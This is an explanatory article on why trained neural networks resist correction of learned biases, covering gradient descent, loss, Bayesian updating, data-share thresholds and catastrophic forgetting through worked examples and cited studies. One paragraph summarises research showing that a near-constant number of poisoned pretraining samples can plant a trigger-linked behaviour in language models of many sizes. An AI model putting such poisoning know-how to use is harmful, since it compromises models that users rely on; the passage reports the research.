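# Why trained neural networks resist correction of a learned bias, and which methods can change them

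## What a trained model stores and what counts as a learned bias

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights until the outputs fit. The examples contain prejudices, popular errors and accidents of data collection, and the network fits those too. A learned bias is a systematic tendency that a network acquired from its training data and that is false, unfair or unreliable outside that data. Developers try to remove such biases with contrary data, meaning new examples that contradict what the model has learned. This often works less well than they hoped, partly because of what training does to the weights.

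### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function to the next layer. In an image classifier, the inputs are pixel values and the outputs are scores for labels such as "cow" or "camel". In a language model, the input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a probability for each possible next token.

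Training needs a measure of how wrong the outputs are. That measure is the loss. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of how language models learn over time, give the usual loss for next-token prediction:

L = −(1/T) · Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

The formula takes the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, for each of the T tokens in a text, and averages the negative logarithms. A probability of 0.5 for the next token adds about 0.7 to the sum, and 0.01 adds about 4.6. The formula doesn't measure whether the text is true, so if the training text repeats a mistake, predicting the mistake lowers the loss.

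Gradient descent lowers the loss. Google's *Linear regression*, a page from an online course, works through it on a model small enough to check by hand. The model predicts a car's miles per gallon as w·x + b, where x is the car's weight in thousands of pounds. (The term b is also called the "bias", which has nothing to do with learned bias.) With w and b both at zero, the model predicts zero for all seven cars in the data, and the loss, here the average squared error, is 303.71. The slope of the loss is −119.7 with respect to w and −34.3 with respect to b, so raising either number lowers the loss. Subtracting 0.01 times its slope from each, where 0.01 is the learning rate, gives w = 1.20 and b = 0.34, and the loss drops to 170.84. Four more steps bring it to 42.17. Training a large network repeats this with billions of slopes at once, usually estimated from a small batch of examples at each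 step.

In Google's table, w is 3.40 after those five steps and still rising, so the model predicts better mileage for heavier cars. The heavier cars in the data actually get worse mileage, and the best-fitting line for the seven cars has w at about −4.57. The loss has fallen by 86 per cent even though the model has the relationship backwards, so a falling loss is weak evidence about what a model has learned.

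A model has converged when further training steps no longer reduce the loss. For a straight-line model, the loss surface is a bowl with one lowest point, and gradient descent settles close to it. Deep networks have no such guarantee, and "trained to convergence" usually means only that the loss curve has flattened. Training of large language models often stops before that point. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six openly documented models, describes five pretraining runs that stop after a fixed number of tokens, with the learning rate still at its peak. The team then averages several late snapshots of the weights and lowers the learning rate in a later stage.

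The token quotas are still very large. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts the most compute-efficient amount of training at roughly 20 tokens per parameter (an adjustable number, nearly always a weight) and reports that recent production systems use hundreds to thousands. One of the smaller K2-Horizon models, with about 5.1 billion parameters, was trained on 21.9 trillion tokens, or more than 4,000 per parameter. "Heavily trained" describes such a model better than "converged", and results from small networks trained until their loss stopped falling may not apply to it.

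### What the weights keep of the data

Once the line fits the seven cars, the model is just two numbers. It doesn't include the list of cars, and countless other lists would have produced the same line. Deleting a mistaken entry from the list afterwards doesn't change the line.

Large language models are also much smaller than their training text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters, about 32 gigabytes on disk, trained on about 7 terabytes of text. To measure how much a model can hold, they trained small language models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so any improvement in prediction must come from memory. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the 8-billion-parameter model could hold about 3.6 gigabytes of specifics, or roughly one two-thousandth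 of its training text, though this is an extrapolation because their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters. On real text, their models memorised particulars until capacity ran out, then increasingly learned general patterns instead.

A trained model's weights contain no file of sentences, but they do retain information about particular training samples, which Morris and colleagues measured. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* states that the models keep no copies of their training data, which is right about the format but too strong if it means that nothing specific survives. The weights don't record the source of a general pattern or a memorised fragment, so a developer who finds out that a training document was wrong cannot simply look up which weights it changed, or undo the change.

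### From pretraining to use

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and it uses a broad body of data. The biggest K2-Horizon model, with a nominal 375 billion parameters, learned to predict the next token on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific writing and multilingual text, a good deal of it machine-written. This stage produces a base model, which continues text well but, as Chen and colleagues note, is poor at following instructions or holding a conversation. The K2 Team then trained the model with the same objective on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text.

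Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, still using gradient descent on the same weights. The dataset can still be large. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest K2-Horizon model used 330 billion tokens, about 2 per cent of its pretraining. In the most common form of fine-tuning, the data are pairs of an instruction and a good response, and the loss is the negative log-probability of the response given the instruction. Many developers add a stage that pushes the model towards responses people prefer, or towards actions that succeed at a task. A bias can enter at any of these stages. A bias from a skewed set of example responses may have been reinforced by much less training than one present throughout the pretraining text.

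After training, the weights stop changing. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) describe a model as "trained once, frozen and deployed". What a user types goes into the prompt, the text that the model receives as input, and does not change the weights. A user who points out an error may well get a better answer for the rest of the conversation, but the next user gets a model with the same weights and, very likely, the same error. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), who work for a company that builds memory systems for AI agents, complain that an agent that resolves a hard request today starts from zero when it gets the same request tomorrow.

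There are two partial exceptions. First, some products save notes about a user and feed them back into later prompts, but the University of Sydney (2025) explains that this happens in the application around the model, and the model itself doesn't change until someone retrains it. Second, conversations can become training data. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on chats from its consumer services unless the user opts out, but it excludes business customers' data by default. A correction might therefore influence a later model, as one of a very large number of conversations. Developers have cost and safety reasons for not updating a deployed model immediately.

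### Four kinds of learned bias

The phrase "learned bias" covers faults that have little in common beyond their origin in data.

One kind of learned bias is a skewed social association. A language model might continue "The nurse picked up" with "her" and "The surgeon picked up" with "his" far more often than the facts about either profession warrant. Every training sentence behind this habit may have been true. The fault is in how often the model predicts each pronoun, and people can disagree about whether those frequencies should match the actual workforce or be the same for both sexes.

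A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. If nearly all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a classifier can score well by responding to grass, but it then fails to recognize a cow on a beach.

A false factual belief is a wrong claim that a model produces across many phrasings, such as that the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. "Belief" here refers only to that pattern of output. This kind of bias can be checked against a definite right answer. A model that drops the claim should also change its outputs on related topics, such as astronauts' eyesight and the width of walls.

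The last kind is a systematic error of judgement, such as the framing effect. Suppose that 600 people are ill and a treatment will save 200 of them, which means that 400 will die. People tend to favour the treatment more when it is described by the number saved than by the number who die, and a model trained on what people write may do the same. Each answer may be reasonable on its own, so the error shows only when the two are compared.

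Evidence about one of these may not apply to another, partly because each is contradicted by different data. For the Great Wall, the contrary data is true statements about the wall. For the cow classifier, it is photographs that break the link between animal and background, and for the nurse, it is a change in frequencies across a great many ordinary sentences. For framing, it is hard to say what a single contrary example would be, since the fault shows only when answers to two questions are compared. The test of success also differs in each case. A method that replaces one stored fact has a clear target, but its success is little evidence of whether it could loosen an association spread over thousands of contexts. Scale matters too, since results from an image classifier with a handful of labels may hold for gradient descent in general or only for that classifier.

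### Stability, plasticity and the routes for contrary data

Any learner that keeps everything in shared weights faces the stability–plasticity dilemma, the tension between keeping what it learned before (stability) and learning from new data (plasticity). *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats this tension as the central problem of updating a model.

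The seven cars show how it arises. The two-number model starts at its best-fitting line, where the loss is about 1.5. It then takes one step of gradient descent, with the same learning rate of 0.01, on only an invented eighth car that weighs 4,400 pounds and does 30 miles per gallon. The prediction for the new car improves from 13.5 to 20.2, but the loss on the original seven rises to about 33. A smaller step would do less damage but also correct less. The example exaggerates the problem, because a network with billions of weights has far more room to change one answer without disturbing the others. Even so, its old and new answers depend on the same weights, and researchers call severe damage of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

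Nothing in the weights marks some previously learned regularities as knowledge and others as prejudice, so a technique that protects the knowledge may well protect the prejudice too.

The strength of the trade-off between retaining old tasks and learning new ones depends on where one measures it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, trained ten small language models on sequences of classification tasks and compared each model's retention with its gains on new tasks. When they measured both in the network's internal representations, the correlation averaged −0.74 and was negative in all 150 combinations of model and measuring method, though the combinations overlap and so are not independent. At the output layer, which ordinary accuracy scores reflect, the correlation averaged −0.13 and its sign varied from model to model.

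Contrary data can reach a model by five routes:

- The prompt puts the data in front of the model as input and changes no weights.
- Fine-tuning runs more gradient descent on a chosen dataset. A popular economy version, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes the original weights and trains a small added correction.
- Model editing makes a targeted change to a few weights, meant to alter one fact or association.
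- Continual learning trains on a sequence of datasets while trying to keep earlier abilities, often by replay, which means mixing old training data in with the new.
- Retraining starts again from random weights on corrected data. It is the only route that never has to dislodge the old tendency, and Chen and colleagues judge it too expensive for frequent updates.

### Three ways a correction can fail

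"The bias persisted" can describe quite different results, and the remedy for one may make another worse.

A model may not change even when training appears to be going well. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) tests a way of writing new knowledge into the rounding slack of a compressed model's weights. In one experiment, a model was taught eight Python programming libraries, one at a time. Accuracy rose by 10.7 points on the libraries the model knew least. It rose by only 2.7 points on the library the model already knew best, although the training loss fell as usual. That experiment concerns missing knowledge, not bias, but a falling loss on data that contradicts a bias likewise does not prove that the correction took hold.

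Fine-tuning may correct a model only on prompts like those used in training. A model fine-tuned on the question "Can you see the Great Wall from the Moon?" may learn to answer no, then repeat the myth when asked to write a children's book about space. A test that reuses the training questions would score this as a complete success. To detect the failure, a test needs other wordings, other tasks, and questions about something else whose answers depend on the corrected fact.

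The remaining possibility is that a correction works but damages the model's other abilities, which a count of corrected errors would not show. In *Safe Error Correction for Language Models* (2026), a laptop-scale study of one small model, LoRA fixed 83.3 per cent of the targeted errors but reduced the model's other abilities by 17 to 75 percentage points. Another method, which left the base weights frozen, fixed only 53.3 per cent of the errors but preserved every ability tested.

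Even apparent damage needs a second test, because a model can stop showing an ability in its answers while the network keeps most of what the ability depends on. Kim and colleagues took models that seemed to have forgotten earlier tasks, froze everything except the output layer, and retrained that layer. For models trained with replay or with an older copy of the model as a teacher, this closed 96 to 99 per cent of the gap to a model that had learned all the tasks together. For models simply fine-tuned on one task after another, it closed about three quarters of the gap.

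## How much a few contrary examples move a trained model

How far a few contrary examples move a trained model depends largely on how the developer trains on them. A reader can check this with a calculator, using a model with one weight.

The model predicts the probability that a record will show outcome A. It learned from 10,000 records, 9,000 of which showed A, so it always predicts 90 per cent. The developer then collects 200 new records, and only 20 of them show A.

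Refitting the model on the old and new records together gives 9,020 out of 10,200, or 88.4 per cent. Training the existing model on only the 200 new records until the loss stops falling gives 10 per cent, the same as if the old records had never existed. Stopping earlier gives a value in between, which depends on the step size and the number of steps.

The model's weight, z, is the log-odds of A, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. It is about 2.20 at 90 per cent, zero at 50 per cent and −2.20 at 10 per cent. If each step subtracts 0.1 times the average slope of the loss over the new records, the model moves like this:

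| Steps on the new records alone | Probability of A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% |
| 2 | 88.5% |
| 10 | 80.8% |
| 36 | 49.8% |
| 300 | 11.0% |
| No limit | 10.0% |

### Surprising examples push harder

The loss for one record is the negative log-probability of what actually happened:

L = −[y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 if the record shows A and 0 if it doesn't. The slope of L with respect to p is (p − y)/(p(1 − p)). The weight determines p through p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). Multiplying the two slopes cancels the p(1 − p), which leaves

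dL/dz = p − y

The slope is the prediction minus the outcome. When the model gives A a probability of 90 per cent, a record with A has a slope of −0.1 and raises the weight slightly, while a record without A has a slope of 0.9 and lowers it nine times as much. The old data has nine records with A for every one without, so these effects cancel and the weight doesn't change. The new data has 20 records with A and 180 without, so the average slope is 0.8. It shrinks to 0.4 when the prediction reaches 50 per cent and to 0.01 at 11 per cent, which is why the last few percentage points take so many steps.

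The same rule applies to the scores a language model computes for each possible next token. If the model gave the actual token a probability of 0.99, the slope for that token's score is 0.01 in size. If it gave the token a probability of 0.001, the slope is 0.999 in size, close to the maximum. A contrary example therefore produces nearly the strongest signal the loss can produce at the output, so a weak signal there doesn't explain why the model resists correction.

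### The missing count

A Bayesian update doesn't need a step size because it keeps counts. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule for an observer who starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely. After k heads in n coin tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (k + 1)/(n + 2). After m more tosses with j heads, it becomes (k + j + 1)/(n + m + 2). Applied to 9,000 out of 10,000 records followed by 20 out of 200, the rule gives 88.4 per cent, the same as pooling them. If the original 90 per cent had come from only 100 records, the same 200 new records would lower the answer to 36.8 per cent.

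Fitting the weight to either set of old records gives 2.20, so gradient descent starts from the same number and follows the same path in both cases. In a large network, a frequent fact may well be stored differently from a rare one, but the update rule still has no term for how much evidence supports an answer.

What it has instead is a set of dials. Richardson (2025), in *Learning with Confidence*, treats the number of training steps as a measure of trust in the new data: zero steps ignore an example, and endless steps on that example alone fit it completely. The learning rate and the number of copies in the dataset work in the same way. Richardson also discusses the Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements, which stores an uncertainty alongside each estimate. The best fraction of the gap to close after a new measurement is

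K = σ²/(σ² + r²)

where σ² is the variance of the current estimate and r² is the variance of the measurement noise. After n equally noisy measurements of a fixed quantity, K works out at 1/(n + 1), so the filter becomes harder to move as evidence accumulates. An ordinary learning rate doesn't adjust itself to the evidence in this way.

Each stopping point in the table is equivalent to assuming a certain number of old records, although nobody chose that number. Stopping after 36 steps gives the same answer as pooling would if the old 90 per cent were based on about 200 records. Stopping after 10 steps corresponds to about 1,500 records. Stopping after two steps comes very close to the right answer for 10,000 records, but nobody would know to stop there without doing the pooling first.

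For linear models, *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (2018) describes stopping training early as equivalent to using a Gaussian prior, a bell-shaped starting belief about the weights. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (2026) warns against applying this result more broadly, because its assumptions are narrow and there is no reason to expect the prior implied by a starting point to match the one the developer wanted.

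A developer who knows the counts can restore them by adding (10,000/200) · (p − 0.9) to the average slope, which makes gradient descent settle at 88.4 per cent. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) uses a similar term for Bayesian logistic regression. The term divides the pull of the prior by the number of new records, so the pull fades as data accumulates. Supplying the counts is easy with one weight, but a large language model has far too many associations for anyone to supply a count for each.

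Even the counts wouldn't determine the right size of a correction, because it depends on where the data came from, and the weight holds no information about that. If A occurred 90 per cent of the time, 200 fairly sampled records would contain about 180 cases of A, with a standard deviation of about four. The observed 20 cases are nearly 38 standard deviations below that. Almost certainly, either the batches describe different populations or the rate changed between them, so 88.4 per cent is a poor estimate for both. If the old records all came from one unrepresentative hospital, the developer should drop them and use 10 per cent, but if the new ones did, the model should stay at 90. Richardson makes a similar point about a classifier for job applications, where past hiring decisions may deserve little trust even when the dataset records them accurately.

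Li and colleagues found that language models misjudge how much weight to give evidence, even when it is in the prompt. They gave nine open-weight models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, either a list of 64 coin tosses or a one-line summary of the counts. They then added the same new tosses to both and measured how far the predictions moved. An ideal observer would treat the old evidence as worth 64 tosses in either form. The models' predictions moved as if the list were worth 20 to 53 tosses and the summary 9 to 151, and the largest models were no more accurate than the smallest. When a reasoning step first wrote the counts into the context, the predictions moved as if the old evidence were worth 58 to 67 tosses in both forms. No weights changed in these experiments, so they don't measure resistance to training. But the fix depended on text that the model could reread, and there is usually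 no such text for a bias learned in training.

### Small steps and small shares

A small learning rate and a small share of contrary data both limit the change, but in different ways. With a step size of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the one-weight model is still at about 87 per cent after 36 steps, and it takes ten times as many steps to make up the difference. The learning rate therefore affects how long the correction takes but not its final size, if training continues. Developers often stop early and keep the rate low because larger changes do more damage to what the model has already learned.

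The share of contrary data changes the endpoint itself. If a fraction s of the training records is new and the rest are old, the pushes cancel at

p = 0.9 − 0.8s

When contrary examples make up 2 per cent of the training data, the result is 88.4 per cent, and at 10 per cent it is 82 per cent. If the replayed old data carries the bias, reaching 50 per cent requires half the training data to be contrary, and extra training steps do not help.

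A larger network can avoid the compromise if something in the input separates the two groups of records, such as a date or the name of a hospital. It can then predict 90 per cent for one group and 10 per cent for the other. Learning that distinction uses some of the network's capacity, and if one group is a small share of the data, the distinction may not reduce the overall loss enough for the network to learn it.

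Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, measured how large a share of the training data a set of facts must make up for a model to learn them. They invented biographies of 320,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and mixed them into ordinary web text in different proportions. They trained language models from scratch on 32 billion tokens of each mixture and asked them to complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

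A model with 70 million parameters scored near zero at every share from 10 to 25 per cent, and its accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30 per cent. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, stayed near zero up to a share of 30 per cent, then reached about 80 per cent accuracy at a share of 40 per cent. Longer training barely helped the small model at a share of 20 per cent, where its accuracy was still near zero after Gu and colleagues trained it on 512 billion tokens, which repeated each biography about 3,000 times.

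One proposed explanation is limited capacity. A model reaches the lowest loss by storing whatever reduces the loss most per unit of capacity, which for a small model is the regularities of web text. A fact is worth storing only if it appears often enough in the training data. In this theory, the threshold frequency is proportional to 1/M^(α+1), where M is the model's capacity and α describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as capacity grows, so larger models have a lower threshold. In a test on biographies of varying frequency, the measured exponent was 1.15, compared with a predicted 1.28.

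One odd consequence is that removing examples can improve accuracy. When Gu and colleagues kept only half of the 1.28 million biographies, without changing the biographies' share of the training data, the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy rose from near zero to 37 per cent, because each remaining biography appeared twice as often. A developer who can include only a limited amount of contrary data might therefore do better with fewer corrections, repeated more often. This is an extrapolation, because the invented biographies did not contradict anything else in the data. Replacing an answer that the rest of the data reinforces may take a higher share of contrary examples, which they did not test.

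In natural text, models sometimes learn rare facts and lose frequent ones. *LMEnt* (2025) tracks facts over 20,000-step intervals of pretraining. It reports an 8 per cent gain among facts that appeared one to ten times in an interval, and a 5.2 per cent loss among those that appeared more than a thousand times. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) finds that when training resumes on a finished model, frequency is still the strongest predictor of whether the model acquires or retains updated knowledge. But the gains on frequently mentioned entities were mostly brief. In one long run with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, factual recall peaked after three to five passes through the new documents and then collapsed, while the model's next-token prediction on those documents kept improving.

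In one well-documented case, the examples' share of the training data hardly matters. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that nearly the same number of malicious examples planted in pretraining data was enough for an attack to work on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger models trained on 20 times as much clean data. This is probably because many such attacks tie the bad behaviour to an unusual trigger, and the clean data contains no evidence against that link. A correction to a common stereotype lacks this advantage, because thousands of ordinary sentences support the stereotype.

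### When the training data disagrees with itself

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0 per cent of the probability divided between it and every error the generator could have produced. Copying the training frequencies would give 50 per cent. When the wrong solutions all followed the same false rule, the figure was 48.8 per cent, or 49.3 per cent when he compared only solutions of equal length.

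When a false rule was consistent, frequency determined which solution the model preferred. With 60 per cent of the solutions following the false rule, the model rated the false solution as more likely in 72 per cent of pairs. At 80 per cent, this rose to 90 per cent of pairs. The evidence comes from a single-author preprint about synthetic mathematics, and its largest models, with about 3 billion parameters, are far below production scale. One false rule of a different design also lost ground to the truth. Still, the main result fits the log-loss slope, which compares the prediction with the text, not with the facts. Most learned biases are closer to the consistent rule than to random errors, so we can't assume that training will favour a few correct examples because they are correct.

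A model can also learn a newer fact and still give the older one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tests four open models on facts that changed over time. It counts only cases where a model could produce the newer fact when the prompt contained a time cue. Without the cue, the models favoured the outdated fact in 4 to 10 per cent of those cases, and the rate was lowest for the smallest model. More contrary data might not correct these errors, since the newer fact was already in the weights.

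### When a few exposures change too much

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) found in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* that even one text can change a language model quite a lot, although the thresholds might suggest that a few examples do nothing. They used Google's Gemini to write 1,320 short texts, ranging from true facts to nonsense, each built around one of twelve keywords. In one text, the keyword "vermilion" was the colour most often associated with joy. For each text, they trained a separate copy of a model, replacing one of the eight examples in each training batch with the text for 20 to 40 batches in a row, at a learning rate of 0.00005.

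After training on the vermilion text, the model also described sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion. Sun and colleagues call this priming. They measure it by dividing the keyword's probability after training by its probability before, averaged over prompts on the same theme. A keyword with a large ratio can still be rare, since a rise from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 is a hundredfold increase. But the keyword also appeared more often in the text the models generated.

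The best predictor of priming was how surprising the keyword was before training. Priming tended to occur if the model had given the keyword a probability below about one in 1,000, and mostly didn't above that level. The pattern held in three families of language models, PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama, and was already visible after three exposures spaced 20 batches apart.

This result conflicts less with Gu and colleagues' thresholds than it seems to. Sun and colleagues inserted one text in every twentieth batch of eight, or one example in 160. Gu and colleagues' 320,000 biographies made up 20 per cent of the data, so each was about one part in 1.6 million. Sun and colleagues' text therefore had roughly ten thousand times the share, although the first figure counts examples and the second counts tokens. They also measured a rise in probability, which is much easier to produce than exact recall.

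The log-loss slope explains only part of the spread in priming. The slope is 0.9 for a keyword with a probability of 0.1 and almost exactly 1 for one with a probability of 0.00001, so the first update pushes both nearly equally. The rarer keyword's probability must rise much further before the model predicts it reliably. If that larger rise explained the priming, priming and memorisation of the text should increase together. They did in PaLM 2 but not in Gemma or Llama, and Sun and colleagues say they do not yet know the mechanism.

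Two methods reduced the priming. The first was to rewrite the text so that related words led up to the surprising one, such as "a bright red-orange color" before "vermilion". This cut the priming score by a median of 75 per cent in PaLM 2 and 50 per cent in the other two models. The second was to discard the largest 8 per cent of the weight changes after training, which cut the score by a median of 96 per cent in PaLM 2. With both methods, the model still learned the original text.

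A new claim can spread too widely or fail to spread where it should, and these are separate problems. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on invented facts, most of which contradicted general knowledge. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They graded the answers with a strict test, which required the right conclusion, and a lenient test, which accepted any answer that stated the fact. If a model was asked whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen and only repeated the melting rule, it would pass the lenient test and fail the strict one.

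When training repeated the same statement in two formats, lenient scores were 26 to 28 points higher than strict ones. With 24 varied examples per fact, the gap was 3 to 4 points. Extending the repeated training to 192 steps did not consistently improve performance on questions that required the model to use the fact. Training on 24 varied ways of asking for the fact, without any worked applications, closed most of the gap.

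## Why training on new data damages old knowledge

A network uses the same weights for its old and new answers, so training on new data changes the old answers too. How much they change depends on how much the old and new answers have in common inside the network, how far the weights move, and how sharply the loss on the old data curves around its minimum.

### How a step on new data changes an old answer

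Let g_new stand for the slopes of the loss on the new data, one for each weight, and g_old for the slopes of the loss on the old data. One step of gradient descent on the new data, with step size η, changes the weights by Δw = −η · g_new. If the step is small, the old loss changes by

g_old · Δw = −η (g_old · g_new)

The dot product g_old · g_new multiplies the two slopes for each weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, the old and new data push the weights in broadly the same direction, so the step also lowers the loss on the old data. If it is negative, they push in opposing directions and the loss on the old data rises.

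At a minimum of the old loss, g_old is zero, and this formula predicts no damage at all. The damage comes from the next term of the approximation, which *Towards guarantees for parameter isolation in continual learning* (2023) writes out in full:

change in old loss ≈ g_old · Δw + ½ · Δwᵀ H Δw

H is the Hessian, a table that describes the curvature of the old loss by listing how fast each slope changes as each weight moves. The new term grows with the square of the distance, so moving twice as far in the same direction does four times the damage.

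Two weights are enough to see both terms at work. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its loss is half the squared error. The old example has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and a target of 2, which the weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1 fit exactly. The new example has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and a target of 3. Training on the new example alone, with a step size of 0.5, gives this:

| Steps on the new example | w₁ | w₂ | New prediction (target 3) | Old prediction (target 2) | Old loss |
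|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.125 |
| No limit | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Before the first step, both old slopes are zero, so the whole rise of 0.5 comes from curvature. Every entry of H is 1 here and w₁ moves by 1, which gives ½ × 1 × 1². By the second step, the weights have left the old minimum, and both old slopes are 1. The new slopes are −1 and 0, so the dot product of the old and new slopes is −1. The first term adds 0.5 to the old loss, and curvature adds another 0.125.

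This damage was avoidable, because w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 fit both examples perfectly. Gradient descent on both examples together would reach these weights. Training on the new example alone can't, because its x₂ is zero, so w₂ never changes. But if the new example had the same inputs as the old one and a different target, no weights could fit both.

Raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount leaves the old prediction unchanged, so this is a flat direction of the old loss. Large networks seem to have a great many such directions. *Local vs Global continual learning* (2024) cites measurements in which most eigenvalues of the Hessian, which measure the loss's curvature along independent directions, were close to zero. Ordinary gradient descent does not restrict its steps to these flat directions. Elastic weight consolidation and sparse memory fine-tuning are two attempts to add such a restriction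 by limiting which weights can change and by how much.

To learn new data without damaging old knowledge, a network also needs spare capacity. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared two small models, one pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000. They fine-tuned both on Spanish, with a penalty for changing predictions on text that each model had generated itself. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one, which had only 6 million parameters, could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English.

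*Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) uses the curvature term to derive an upper bound on forgetting, equal to half the largest eigenvalue of H times the squared distance that the weights move. In the two-weight example, the largest eigenvalue is 2, so the bound for the first step is 1, and the actual damage was 0.5. The same bound appears in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024). In that paper, language models trained on two tasks in a row forgot more of the first task when it was a safety task than when it was a capability task. One possible explanation is that safety training leads to a sharper minimum than capability training does.

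The assumption that g_old is zero may not hold for large models, because their training often stops before reaching a minimum. Even at an exact minimum, only the average slope is zero. The slopes for individual examples can be large and cancel out, as they did for the 9,000 records with outcome A and the 1,000 without. A step on new data can therefore make some old answers much worse and others better while the average old loss hardly changes.

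### The first demonstrations

Psychologists encountered this problem when they tried to model human memory with neural networks. In *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen (1989) taught a small network arithmetic in roughly the order a child might learn it. They trained it on the 17 single-digit sums that involve adding one until it answered all of them correctly, and then on the 17 that involve adding two. After a single pass through the second set, the network's answers to the first set were often closer to a wrong number than to the right one. Its answers to 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 also got worse at first, even though those sums were in both sets.

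McCloskey and Cohen also compared a network with people, using a 1959 experiment in which participants learned one list of paired items, then a second list that matched the same cues with new responses. After the same amount of practice on the second list, people retained about 50 per cent of the first list and the network retained almost none of it. The network easily learned all the pairs when trained on both lists together, so it had enough capacity, and the forgetting came from training on one list after the other. They tried adding units, changing the learning rate, freezing some weights and giving the network extra practice on the first list, but none solved the problem.

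In *Connectionist Models of Recognition Memory* (1990), Roger Ratcliff found much the same in networks trained to recognise items they had seen before. One round of training on something new caused a significant loss of well-learned items. A larger network retained items better when it had learned them in groups rather than one at a time, but the losses were still large.

These networks were tiny and started from random weights. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022), a survey, cites evidence that pretrained models forget less than randomly initialised ones, and links this to a tendency to settle in flatter minima.

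### Adding facts and contradicting them

The 1989 network lost the ability to add one after it was trained to add two, even though the new sums did not contradict what it had learned. Pretrained language models retain old knowledge far better when new data is compatible with it, but they do worse when the new data contradicts it, as data for correcting a bias always does.

*In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two cases in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J-6B. The researchers trained each model on 2,000 short factual statements, such as "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is French", and then on 1,000 more that didn't conflict with them. When all its weights could change, GPT-2 Small still recalled about 93 per cent of the original facts. When the researchers updated only units that earlier training had used little, it recalled more than 98 per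 cent, but needed more units to learn the new facts.

Next, they trained the model on statements that contradicted the 1,000 facts from the second round. The original 2,000 facts concerned other subjects, and no statement in this round disputed them. They collapsed all the same. Clemente and colleagues repeated the test with only 100 and only 10 contradictions, and also tried confining the changes to the 8,000 units with the largest slopes on the new statements. These are the shares of the original 2,000 facts that GPT-2 Small still recalled, averaged over five runs:

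| Contradictions | All weights trained | 8,000 units trained |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 59.6% |
| 100 | 23.8% | 54.2% |
| 1,000 | 18.2% | 19.9% |

In every case in the table, the model learned at least 96 per cent of the contradictions. Restricting training to the least-used units didn't solve the problem either. With 1,000 contradictions and 8,000 such units, the model learned only 28 per cent of the contradictions and kept only 22 per cent of the old facts.

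Under full fine-tuning, contradictions took twice as many epochs (passes through the data) to learn as harmless additions. The curvature formula may explain why that matters, although Clemente and colleagues didn't establish a mechanism. A model that gives its old answer a probability of 99 per cent has to undo that preference before it can adopt another, a step that a model with no firm answer can skip. If the extra training moves the weights twice as far in the same direction, the damage under the formula is four times as large. This would also fit the failed attempts, because a loss that stays high keeps moving the weights.

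The larger models showed the same contrast. GPT-2 XL lost many old facts even in runs where it failed to learn the contradictions. With LoRA, which Clemente and colleagues ran at fixed settings, the models struggled to learn the contradictions and still forgot old facts. GPT-2 XL retained the tracked facts well after harmless additions, but this is limited evidence that its other knowledge survived, because the 2,000 tracked facts are a tiny part of what the model stores and nobody measured the rest.

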